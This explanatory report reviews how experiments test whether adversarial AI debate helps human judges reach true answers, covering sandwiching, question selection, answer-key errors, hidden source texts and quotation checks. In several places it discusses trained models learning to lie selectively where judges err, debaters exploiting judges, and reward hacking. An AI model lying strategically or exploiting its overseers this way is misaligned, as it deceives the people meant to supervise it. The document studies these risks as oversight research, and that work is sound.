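# Designing experiments that test whether adversarial debate helps people reach true answers

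## What a debate experiment tests

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which to believe. In much of language model training, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a model knows far more than its raters, the raters may reward answers that only sound right, and training will then produce more of those. Debate is one candidate for supervision that still works in this situation, and researchers call the search for such supervision scalable oversight.

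A debate experiment tests the procedure on people. The experimenters choose questions whose answers they already know, have two informed parties argue over them in front of someone who lacks the information, and count how often that person reaches the correct answer.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

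"AI safety via debate" uses a running example about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point but can weigh each one once an agent raises it. The exchange deliberately leaves out nearly everything else about Alaska and Bali. A strong agent would have steered the debate towards any objection that could win, so the line of argument the agents followed is evidence about the ones they skipped.

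The proposal depends on its stated central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar facing a capable opponent tends to lose, and training pushes both agents towards honesty. Whether it holds in any particular setting is, according to the proposal, an empirical question.

There is a mathematical argument for optimism about debate. It models the human judge as an algorithm H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H can decide problems in the class P. If one agent can show H a supporting argument x, H can decide problems in NP, where the answer is yes exactly when there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent can then reply with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y, so the argument has to survive every possible rebuttal. With polynomially many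 rounds and perfect play on both sides, H can judge every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes working out perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, instead of going through the whole range.

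### Why the hope is partly about people

Unlike the idealised judge H, people misread statements and favour some answers, and Irving and colleagues list ways this could make debate fail. One is belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that changes the judge's mind. Another is incomprehension. Two agents arguing over a proof thousands of pages long can narrow their dispute to a single inference, but that inference may concern mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. A person might still be able to check it by its logical form, but nobody knows in advance how reliably people do that.

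Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these worries into a research programme. On their account, debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It should take judges well past what they could do alone if they can follow reasoning they could not have produced and will drop a bias when someone points it out. But if a judge welcomes anything that confirms a prior view, the agents have a reason to supply it, and training will teach them the most effective way to do so. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this an intuition and allow that the threshold may differ between questions. They saw no way to find out whether people are above it except by experiment.

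Language models in 2019 could not hold a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. Models now argue well enough to take those roles, but the question they posed for such an experiment still applies: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Because the question is about the winning strategy, testing debaters picked at random is not enough. They may lose when they lie simply because they are bad at lying, and practised liars could still beat honest debaters.

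### Sandwiching

Debate is hard to test because it is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and an experiment has to score the answers. The usual solution is a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, non-experts who cannot do the task reliably and experts who can do it properly. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but cannot be relied on to use it well. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

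Medical advice is the standard example. A language model has learned from a great deal of sound research, but also from much that doctors have since debunked. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can use any method they like to get advice from the model that clinicians later judge to be reliable. These people are in the same position that everyone would be in with a system more capable than any human, except that here clinicians can catch their mistakes.

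Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways, and most debate experiments with human judges do the same. In their study, participants talked to a model they could not retrain, and the researchers used an existing answer key instead of experts. The answer key makes the study much cheaper but leaves the upper limit vaguer, because it does not show how well an expert would have done with the same model. The lack of retraining is a more serious limitation, because debate was originally proposed as a training method.

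Debate also has a particular advantage for sandwiching, as Bowman and colleagues point out. An agent assigned to defend the wrong answer will look for the most compelling case for it, even if the underlying model is normally helpful. Participants therefore face something close to a capable deceiver before one appears.

### One trial from start to finish

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes trials at New York University that contain all the usual parts of a debate experiment. The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical question from the same dataset, about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group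 of humans. The true answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the distractor, or plausible wrong answer, is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters.

In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, both debaters can read the whole story but the judge cannot. The experimenters create this gap in knowledge, called an information asymmetry, by withholding the text. A random draw decides which answer each debater defends, so one of them must argue for a wrong answer, such as one about bounty hunters who never appear in the story. Before the debate, the judge writes down a probability for each answer. Because the stories are fiction, these probabilities nearly always start close to even.

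The debaters then write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge can trust that the words are in the story, but not necessarily how a debater uses them. For example, in the written arguments that Parrish and colleagues collected on the alien ship, both sides quote the line in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. One side takes it at face value, while the other says such a concern is typical of bounty hunters.

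Next the judge replies, either by questioning a debater or by saying what still bothers them, and updates their probabilities, which the debaters see. The debaters then answer, but the software holds back their speeches until both are in, because the dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay would reveal who is lying. After every round the judge chooses whether to go on or stop, and their probabilities when they stop are the verdict.

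At the end, the judge scores log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the true answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice scores about −0.42 after ending at 80 per cent on the true answer, or about −2.42 after ending at 80 per cent on the distractor. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Everyone then learns which answer was right.

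Some studies leave out parts of this. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges read one finished argument for each answer and could not ask questions, so the protocol was static, unlike the interactive one used by Michael and colleagues.

Each trial produces one verdict, and judge accuracy is the share of verdicts over many trials that favour the true answer. To tell whether debate helps, experimenters need to compare that accuracy with a baseline. The baseline may be judges who answer without help, or consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who, in most experiments, argues for the wrong answer half the time.

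### Three conclusions from one number

If judges do better with debate than without it, a reader may conclude that debate helps these judges now, that it will help more as debaters improve, or that training models to win debates would make them truthful. Each conclusion needs a different kind of experiment to test it.

A controlled comparison is enough to test the claim about the present. It gives the same questions to the same sort of judge, with and without an opposing side. Two studies also ask each judge for an answer before the session starts, to see who changed their mind and in which direction (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*; Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The results of such a study are specific to its mix of judges, questions and debaters.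 A clumsy debater can skew them, making debate look better than it is when arguing for the false answer and useless when arguing for the true one.

Let D(s) be judge accuracy when the debaters have skill s, and C(s) be accuracy in the comparison condition with an adviser of the same skill. Debate helps now if D is above C at one value of s. To learn whether the advantage grows with skill, an experimenter has to measure the gap at several values. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built 20 debaters from four language models, partly by best-of-N sampling, which generates N arguments and keeps the one a model rates most persuasive. They ranked the debaters by how often a judge sided with them, which requires no answer key, and then checked whether accuracy rose with rank. The judge in that tournament was GPT-4-Turbo, so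 the ranking measures how well the debaters persuade a model. It also helps to examine D and C separately, because the gap can widen when C falls while D stays the same. Michael and colleagues made a similar comparison on a smaller scale, between human debaters and GPT-4, but people and a model differ in more than skill.

A related design tests what a debater could gain by exploiting the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a detective story fixed and changes how one side argues, for instance by adding professional-sounding jargon. All the judges see a debate of some kind, so the study can show that rhetoric changes verdicts, but not whether judges do better with a debate than without one.

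Testing the claim about training requires models trained on verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment. Carro and colleagues describe two more from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge. Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with ordinary training on AI feedback to see which led to less reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task).

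Irving and colleagues partly endorse inferring the effect of training from experiments with fixed debaters. In their proposal no agent has to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and after training the system answers without a debate. For experiments they nevertheless assign one side to lie, because if the honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training to optimal play would arrive at it. A high average win rate for the honest debater does not meet that condition. If, hypothetically, judges were right 85 per cent of the time, the liar would still win on the other 15 per cent of questions, and training would reward a model that could recognise those questions and lie on them. Agents that have all become honest might also lose the ability to expose a lie during training, so that lying starts to win again and the cycle repeats.

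In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) show that wherever a debate protocol of the kind they define exists, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. But their judge is again an algorithm. Experiments with people can measure how far human judges fall short of it. This also matters for training, since developers would probably train a model to imitate human verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and let it judge most of the debates.

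The table lists the seven studies with human judges that supply most of the evidence on design. None trained its debaters on its human judges' verdicts, so they mainly test whether debate helps now. Four took their questions from QuALITY.

| Study | Debaters | Human judges | Task | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 14 freelance writers, one argument per answer | 194 crowdworkers, 90 seconds with the story and arguments | QuALITY stories | Story with quoted snippets; story alone |
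| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Freelance writers, who added counter-arguments | 16 freelancers chosen from 32, up to 5 minutes per judgement | QuALITY stories | Story with quoted snippets |
| Michael and colleagues | People, many of them competitive debaters; GPT-4 | Drawn from the same 19 participants, without access to the story | QuALITY stories | Consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 21 annotators kept from 30, without access to the story | QuALITY stories | Consultancy; judges with no help |
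| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68 online participants, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19 | True-or-false claims about COVID-19 | Consultancy; each judge's earlier answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | 369 online participants, one debate each | Detective stories with a known culprit | Debates without the added rhetoric |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 507 online participants across five conditions | Claims about science and technology | Consultancy; each judge's earlier answer |

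## Choosing questions with known answers

To score a judge, an experimenter has to know the right answer to every question. The judge must not already know it, or the debate can't help, and a debater must be able to argue for the wrong answer without sounding absurd. These requirements are hard to meet together, because when an answer is beyond doubt, the judge often knows it already or nobody can make a decent case against it. Experts may also disagree on questions where both answers have a decent case, so the answer the experimenter treats as correct may be wrong.

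Fiction, such as the stories in QuALITY, is a convenient source of questions with known answers. A story's writer decides what happened in it, few judges will have read an obscure story, and a long text usually contains some lines that seem to support a wrong answer.

### Filtering the QuALITY questions

Crowdworkers wrote the QuALITY questions after reading a whole text. Each question has four possible answers, and the dataset's designers encouraged the writers to make the wrong ones tempting. Other crowdworkers then tried to answer, some with unlimited time and others with only 45 seconds with the text. They also rated whether each question was clear, how much of the text it required, and which wrong answer was the best distractor.

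Khan and colleagues used these records to choose their questions. They took only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain texts. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to have read them. They then applied several filters to the questions. Each filter removes one kind of bad question and also narrows what the experiment can show.

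Several of the filters guard against a wrong answer key. Every untimed reader had to choose the keyed answer and rate the question answerable and unambiguous, and the question writer's answer had to match the one the readers voted for. Ambiguous questions can still pass these filters, because QuALITY had only three untimed readers per question in one part of the dataset and five in another. If 70 per cent of careful readers would pick the keyed answer to an ambiguous question, three readers would all pick it about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), and five would about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Requiring agreement also excludes questions on which careful readers differ, and those are some of the questions on which a person supervising an AI system would most want help.

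A question passes the filter only if fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds answered it correctly. This removes questions that anyone can answer by skimming, which would make for trivial debates. Readers may still be able to guess the answer, since choosing at random among four answers is right 25 per cent of the time and a question that 40 per cent of the hurried readers got right would still pass. The filter may also favour questions where a quick look at the story is misleading, which would help the dishonest debater.

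The untimed readers also had to give the question an average score of at least 1.5 for how much context it required. Michael and colleagues similarly dropped questions that one or two sentences of the story would settle, because a debater could end the argument with a single quotation. The questions that remain tend to depend on evidence scattered across the story, which is hard to present in these experiments because judges see only short quotations. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates their judges got wrong and found that 26 per cent involved a true answer that was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and 14 per cent involved one that required large inferences beyond the text. Some apparent failures of debate may therefore come from the choice of questions.

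Finally, the researchers reduced the four answers to two, the keyed answer and the best distractor. This gives the dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend, so the honest one can't win just because the alternative is silly. They also read every pair and removed questions that no longer made sense with two answers, such as those with an "all of the above" option. The reduction raises the score for guessing from 25 to 50 per cent. It also guarantees that one of the two answers is right, which a person asking an AI system a real question can't assume.

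### When the answer key is wrong

Even after filtering, some keyed answers are doubtful. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate each keyed answer after the debate from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters chose the middle rating (ambiguous or arguable) 10 per cent of the time and one of the two lowest ratings 3 per cent of the time.

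A judge with access to the whole story would score 100 − 5 − 3 = 92 per cent if they matched the key on half of the arguable questions and none of the wrongly keyed ones. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5 per cent, and the difference may come from rounding. Their judges scored 84 per cent in debates between people, which is 16 points short of 100 per cent but only about 8 points short of the best score they could expect.

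A faulty key also shrinks the difference between conditions. Let *a* be the probability that a judge picks the better answer when there is one. On the 87 per cent of questions with a sound key, the judge matches the key with probability *a*. On the 3 per cent with a wrong key, the judge matches it only by making a mistake, with probability 1 − *a*. On the arguable 10 per cent, the judge matches it half the time. The measured accuracy is then

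0.87*a* + 0.03(1 − *a*) + 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.84*a*.

On these assumptions, the 84 per cent that judges scored in human debates corresponds to an *a* of about 90 per cent, and the 74 per cent they scored in human consultancies corresponds to about 79 per cent. A real advantage of 12 points is measured as 10. These errors make debate look less useful than it is, but they would not reverse the result if they are equally common in both conditions.

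The estimate of the ceiling is rough because one of the two debaters rating each answer had just argued against it, which may have made it seem more doubtful. Judges can also beat the ceiling by working out which answer the question writer had in mind, even if that answer is wrong. Michael and colleagues told judges to look for the answer the writer had marked as correct, and explained to everyone how the questions came about. When a question is flawed, the debaters end up arguing about what the writer meant and what mistakes the writer might have made.

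The judges seem to have been fairly good at this. A ceiling of 92 per cent implies that faulty keys would make them wrong in about 12 of the 154 human debates. Michael and colleagues attributed only 13 per cent of the judges' errors, or about three debates, to a false presupposition or a plainly wrong keyed answer. Arguable questions may account for a few more.

The accuracy figure therefore includes some skill at guessing what crowdworkers meant, which would be of no use in a deployed system. Someone who asks an AI system an ambiguous question has their own reasons for asking, and Michael and colleagues point out that the debaters would have to find out what that person wants to know. This would also give a debater a chance to persuade the person to accept an interpretation of the question that suits its answer.

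### Other ways of fixing the truth

The three studies with human judges that did not use QuALITY built question sets of their own.

| Question set | Who decided the true answer | Where the false answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: 4 detective stories | The author of each story | The innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website voted most likely to be guilty |
| Rahman and colleagues: 121 claims about COVID-19 | Experts who checked each claim against journal articles | The opposite verdict on the same claim |
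| Carro and colleagues: 100 pairs of statements on 10 technologies and discoveries | The researchers, using sources such as NASA | The researchers, who wrote a false statement of similar length and detail |

An author can decide who committed a fictional crime, but the clues may not be enough to prove it. In one story Liu and colleagues used, a high-school quarterback disappears. His mother says he left his packed lunch at home, but the young detectives have seen it in his locker. She confesses, and they find him locked in her basement. The evidence is much weaker in another story, where a famous thief is hiding among four train porters and a passenger's briefcase has gone missing. The detective clears Porter 2, the debaters' rival suspect, because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, which a sophisticated criminal supposedly would not do. He settles on Porter 3 largely by elimination,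 and the story ends before anyone has found the stolen passport. A judge who reasonably rejected this reasoning would still be marked wrong.

Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues showed six language models the four debates without added rhetoric. The models picked the culprit in 13 of 24 verdicts, just over half. The debates may have been evenly matched, or the clues may have been too weak to identify anyone, and four stories are too few to tell which. This uncertainty matters less for a study of rhetoric than for a test of whether debate leads people to the truth.

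The truth of a real-world claim depends on the evidence and on how precisely the claim is worded. The COVID-19 claims came from Check-COVID, a fact-checking dataset. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen them against six criteria and then selected from them by hand. The criteria required, for example, that the false version be plausible, that the writing style not give away the answer, and that the claim not depend on its date. Their list still includes the claim that men "often" have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Two people could agree on the data but disagree about whether it justifies the word "often".

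Carro and colleagues state that no domain experts checked their statements. One of their ten topics is whether 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, and the answer depends on how complete printed tissue must be to count as an organ. Researchers who write their own questions could estimate the extent of such problems as Michael and colleagues did, by asking informed people to rate the answers in the answer key.

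A set of true-or-false claims can also be unbalanced. Rahman and colleagues balanced true and false claims for their human judges, but of their 184 claims about climate change, which only language models judged, 146 were true. A judge who always answered "true" would score 79 per cent on that set without reading the debates. Pairing each true answer with a false one and randomising which comes first, as the QuALITY experiments do, removes this problem.

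### What judges know or can look up

Testing people with only the question and the two answers is a better check on prior knowledge than asking judges how sure they are. In 91 per cent of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45 and 55 per cent. Yet when Khan and colleagues gave people only the question and the two answers, they chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. People who feel they are guessing may still pick up clues from the wording of the answers or from a general sense of how stories go.

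Judges know more about real-world topics than about a story they haven't read. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right about 63 per cent of the time before the debates began. This leaves less room for improvement, but these judges have views that a debate can change, unlike people asked about an unknown story.

Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people had some opinion but little knowledge, and their judges were right 48 per cent of the time before the debate. The score was close to 50 per cent partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the technology, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It therefore does not show that people in general know nothing about the subject.

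In an online study, judges may also look up the answer. They can search for a claim about COVID-19 or quantum computers in seconds. The QuALITY stories are online too, so a judge could paste a debater's quotation into a search engine. Chatbots make the problem worse. On the questions that Carro and colleagues wrote, language models without an induced false belief were right about 80 per cent of the time before seeing any debate, while people were right only 58 per cent of the time after reading one. A judge who secretly asked a chatbot would probably have done better than one who relied on the debate, and the experimenters would have wrongly credited the debate. Supervised sessions would make cheating harder. Online, experimenters can at least record when a judge leaves the page.

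A language model that judges debates may have seen the source in training, which is called contamination. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was probably trained on the Gutenberg stories. This does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, but a model judge could answer from memory instead of using the debate. Khan and colleagues tested for this by giving model judges the questions without any arguments, and the models scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing.

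That result applies to the models of the time, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo. QuALITY dates from 2022, so newer models may have trained on its questions and answers as well as its stories, and experimenters need to test each new judge. Even a score of 50 per cent is not conclusive, because a model given only a one-line question may not recall the story until the debaters quote passages from it.

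### When the false answer is indefensible

Mathematics and programming questions have the most reliable answer keys. A computer can check a formal proof, recalculate a number or run a program against tests, although a faulty program can pass incomplete tests. However, none of the seven studies with human judges used such questions, and experiments with model debaters suggest why they are awkward to use.

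Khan and colleagues tried MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Models had great difficulty constructing a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and often conceded or pointed out the errors they had put into their own working. If judges are accurate when the arguments for wrong answers are this weak, that is little evidence that debate helps them find the truth.

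Questions can also be too hard for the debaters. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by specialists. GPT-4 could answer fewer than 40 per cent of them correctly. They report from informal observation that the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case, so the judge learned little from them. A good question has to be too hard for the judge alone but not for the debaters. Models are now much stronger than GPT-4, so questions that were too hard for debaters then may be suitable now.

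Some newer evidence on these subjects comes from model judges rather than people. Carro and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from debate on code and logic tasks when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues, training improved accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters can therefore sometimes defend false mathematical answers, but an experimenter should check that the chosen debaters can do so before recruiting people.

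With real-world claims, the strength of the false side depends on what others have already written. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters web sources on both sides, collecting 15 search results per claim and using GPT-4o to expand the short extracts. Accurate sources were easy to find, but misinformation often required targeted searches of unreliable sites, so the false side probably had better material on some claims than on others. Liu and colleagues could control the false side's material more closely because all the evidence was in the story. They had a model write two reasons to suspect each character and two to think them innocent, so both debaters started with similar amounts of material.

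### Running out of questions

A human judge who follows a debate about a story learns part of its plot, which could give away the answer to another question about the same story. Khan and colleagues therefore used only one question per story, which left them with 200 usable questions for human judges. They used 144 of these in seven rounds of trials and 47 in the main test. Model judges retain nothing from earlier sessions, so the researchers could run every experiment on the same several hundred questions.

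Because of the shortage, they also tested human judges without help on a separate batch of 24 questions. Judges scored 88 per cent with debate and 60 per cent without help. Some of the 28-point difference could come from the unaided batch being harder, although it would have to be much harder to explain most of it.

Michael and colleagues reused stories by letting different participants judge different questions about the same story, but no participant could judge more than one question per story. Reusing stories means the verdicts are not independent, which complicates the statistics.

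Another solution is to give each person a single debate, as Liu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did. Researchers can then reuse the same questions with any number of judges, but they need hundreds of participants, who get little practice at judging. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges completed an average of almost nine debates each, all about COVID-19. Something they learned in one debate could have helped them in a later one, even though the claims were different.

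## Keeping the judge less informed than the debaters

Debate can only help a judge who lacks something the debaters have. When the questions are about a story the judge hasn't read, the experimenter controls this gap by deciding how much of the story the judge sees. A claim about technology or a programming problem has no source text to withhold, so the debaters must know more than the judge or reason better. Most of the clear positive results come from experiments that hid the source text, and we don't yet know how much of the benefit remains when nothing is hidden.

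### Four kinds of gap

Hiding the text from the judge resembles supervising a system that has read far more than its supervisor ever will, such as all of a large company's records. This gap in information is the easiest kind to control. The same person can debate one story and judge another, as participants did in the study by Michael and colleagues, and even a strong language model can judge if it has never seen the text. But the debaters are no better at reasoning than the judge, so once a debater quotes the decisive line, the judge can understand it as well as anyone. A human judge may not understand an argument as well when it comes from a system that reasons better than people do.

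Limiting the judge's reading time resembles checking a long report before a deadline, when a supervisor could verify any single point but not all of them. This is realistic, since people often check AI output this way now. Judges can also ignore the debaters and search the text themselves.

Experiments come closest to the situation debate was designed for when the debaters are more capable than the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that AI systems will eventually differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so an experiment that only hides information from the judge is too narrow a test. However, debaters who clearly exceed human judges have been hard to find, so most experiments of this kind use a strong model as debater and a weaker model as judge in place of a person.

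Experimenters can create a similar gap with human judges by choosing topics outside their expertise. Carro and colleagues had lay participants judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The participants were much like an official who has to act on technical advice. The debaters were not given the answers, so the gap depended on how much more the model knew than the participants. Carro and colleagues used benchmark scores to show that their debater was more capable than their model judges, and they acknowledge that this is a limited measure.

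### Ninety seconds with the story

Both studies by Parrish and colleagues limited the judge's time. In the single-turn study, freelance writers read QuALITY stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned answer in up to 500 characters and backed it with one to three snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters. The 194 crowdworkers who judged could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a 90-second timer, which opened the whole story, though reading it all would take about 20 minutes at an ordinary pace.

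Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions, in which judges saw the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, or the story with the snippets and the arguments. Judges could click on a snippet to go to its place in the story. They rotated through the conditions but never judged the same question in more than one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, split by how the researchers had picked the distractor.

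| Why the researchers picked the distractor | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It often fooled hurried readers, and careful readers rated it most tempting | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| It often fooled hurried readers | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers rated it most tempting | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points, and accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower when judges also saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. But writers on opposing sides had chosen the snippets to help them win. If competing evidence counts as part of debate, it is fairer to compare the full set of materials with the story alone, and by that comparison judges gained 1 to 5 points.

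Many judges may have paid little attention to the arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words and take some 40 seconds to read, yet the median judge finished in 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them. Judges must have either skimmed the arguments or read them instead of searching the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, and 21 said they ignored them from the start or gave up on them after finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, but those who reported reading the snippets did better than those who did not.

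The time limit does not seem to explain the result by itself. In pilot rounds, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in performance, though even 120 seconds is very short. They suspected another cause, that the writers had worked independently and so nobody had pointed out what was wrong with the other side's argument.

The two-turn study tested that explanation. New freelance writers each received an existing argument and wrote a counter-argument, to which they could add further snippets. Sixteen judges made two judgements on each question, first after the opening material and again after the counter-arguments. Each time, they had up to five minutes and access to the story. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the snippets from both rounds but no arguments. Judges answered on a slider that let them abstain. Parrish and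 colleagues first set their pay so that abstaining was worthwhile below 60 per cent confidence, and later raised that threshold to 75 per cent.

On the first pay scheme, judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent after the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8 and 17.5 per cent without any arguments. Excluding abstentions, they were right 78 per cent of the time with arguments and 81 per cent without. On the scheme that encouraged abstaining, both figures were 83 per cent. A statistical test that also excluded abstentions found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the pay scheme.

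Badly written arguments are an unlikely explanation. The researchers read all the arguments for four stories and gave them average ratings above 7 out of 10. They judged that 90 per cent of the counter-arguments for true answers, and 85 per cent of those for false ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The way the researchers chose the judges may matter more. They started with 32 people and kept the half who did best in a pilot when they could open the story. This may have favoured people who are good at finding answers in a text and so have the least need of debaters.

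### What changed before the positive results

A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help on questions from the same dataset, but they had changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judges, recruited practised debaters, set no time limit, and let judges question the debaters and prolong the debate, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average. They also compared debate with consultancy, whereas Parrish and colleagues had compared arguments with snippets.

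Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for the better result. Debaters who may always face another round have a stronger incentive to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. Judges who can ask questions get answers to their doubts. Judges who can't skim the story have to pay attention to the debate.

Later evidence counts against the second reason. Khan and colleagues also hid the story, and their human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. A long exchange may not be essential either. When Khan and colleagues had language models judge debates about hidden stories, the models were most accurate after only one or two rounds. Human judges may differ, and nobody has run the same test with them.

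Hiding the story is a more plausible cause. It lowers the judge's unaided accuracy, leaving more room for the debaters to help. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges scored 60 per cent, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges were already right about two-thirds of the time after 90 seconds with the story. But hiding the story does not guarantee a benefit over consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges scored 78 per cent with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy, a difference that chance could easily explain.

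The change of comparison is harder to rule out, because consultancy is probably easier to beat than a set of well-chosen quotations. Judges in Khan and colleagues' study also did better with debate than unaided, but the unaided judges had no quotations from the story. These results are therefore all consistent with the finding that evidence helps and arguments add nothing to it. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary both the judges' access to the story (90 seconds or none) and the help they receive (quotations alone or quotations with arguments), and test all four combinations. None of the seven studies with human judges did this.

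### Quotations the judge can trust

Judges who cannot read the story need protection against invented evidence. Khan and colleagues had debaters tag their quotations, and a program compared each one with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled exact matches as verified. The judge had no reason to trust a quotation that did not match or was not tagged. Khan and colleagues told judges to believe only verified quotations, but some model judges gave weight to the others anyway.

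A verified quotation can still mislead, for instance if it stops just before a sentence that reverses its meaning. An opponent who has read the story can point this out, but only if they notice the omission and have space to reply.

Length limits keep debaters from showing the judge the whole story. Michael and colleagues used stories that averaged 27,700 characters, so their limit on quotations allowed debaters to reveal at most 1.8 per cent of the text in a round. Human debates revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average, or fewer than 1,000 characters. Khan and colleagues instead limited each debater to 150 words per round for three rounds.

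Judges see so little of the text that the choice of quotations matters a great deal. Human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story, more than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. This suggests that an opponent helps in some way that extra evidence does not. GPT-4 chose quotations poorly. Its debates revealed only about 1.7 per cent of the story, going by its average quotation length and number of rounds, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues found that in 67 per cent of the debates their human judges got wrong, the debater with the true answer had also chosen poor quotations.

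Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the false answer could make things up. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding the debaters' arguments lowered accuracy in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues still used both in their other experiments because they considered this more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

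This fits what Parrish and colleagues found with people, who also did best with snippets and no arguments. It suggests that much of the benefit of debate in these experiments comes from two opponents searching a text for evidence, and less from their reasoning about it. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the trials, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations. The contest may still be useful, since opposing debaters chose those quotations.

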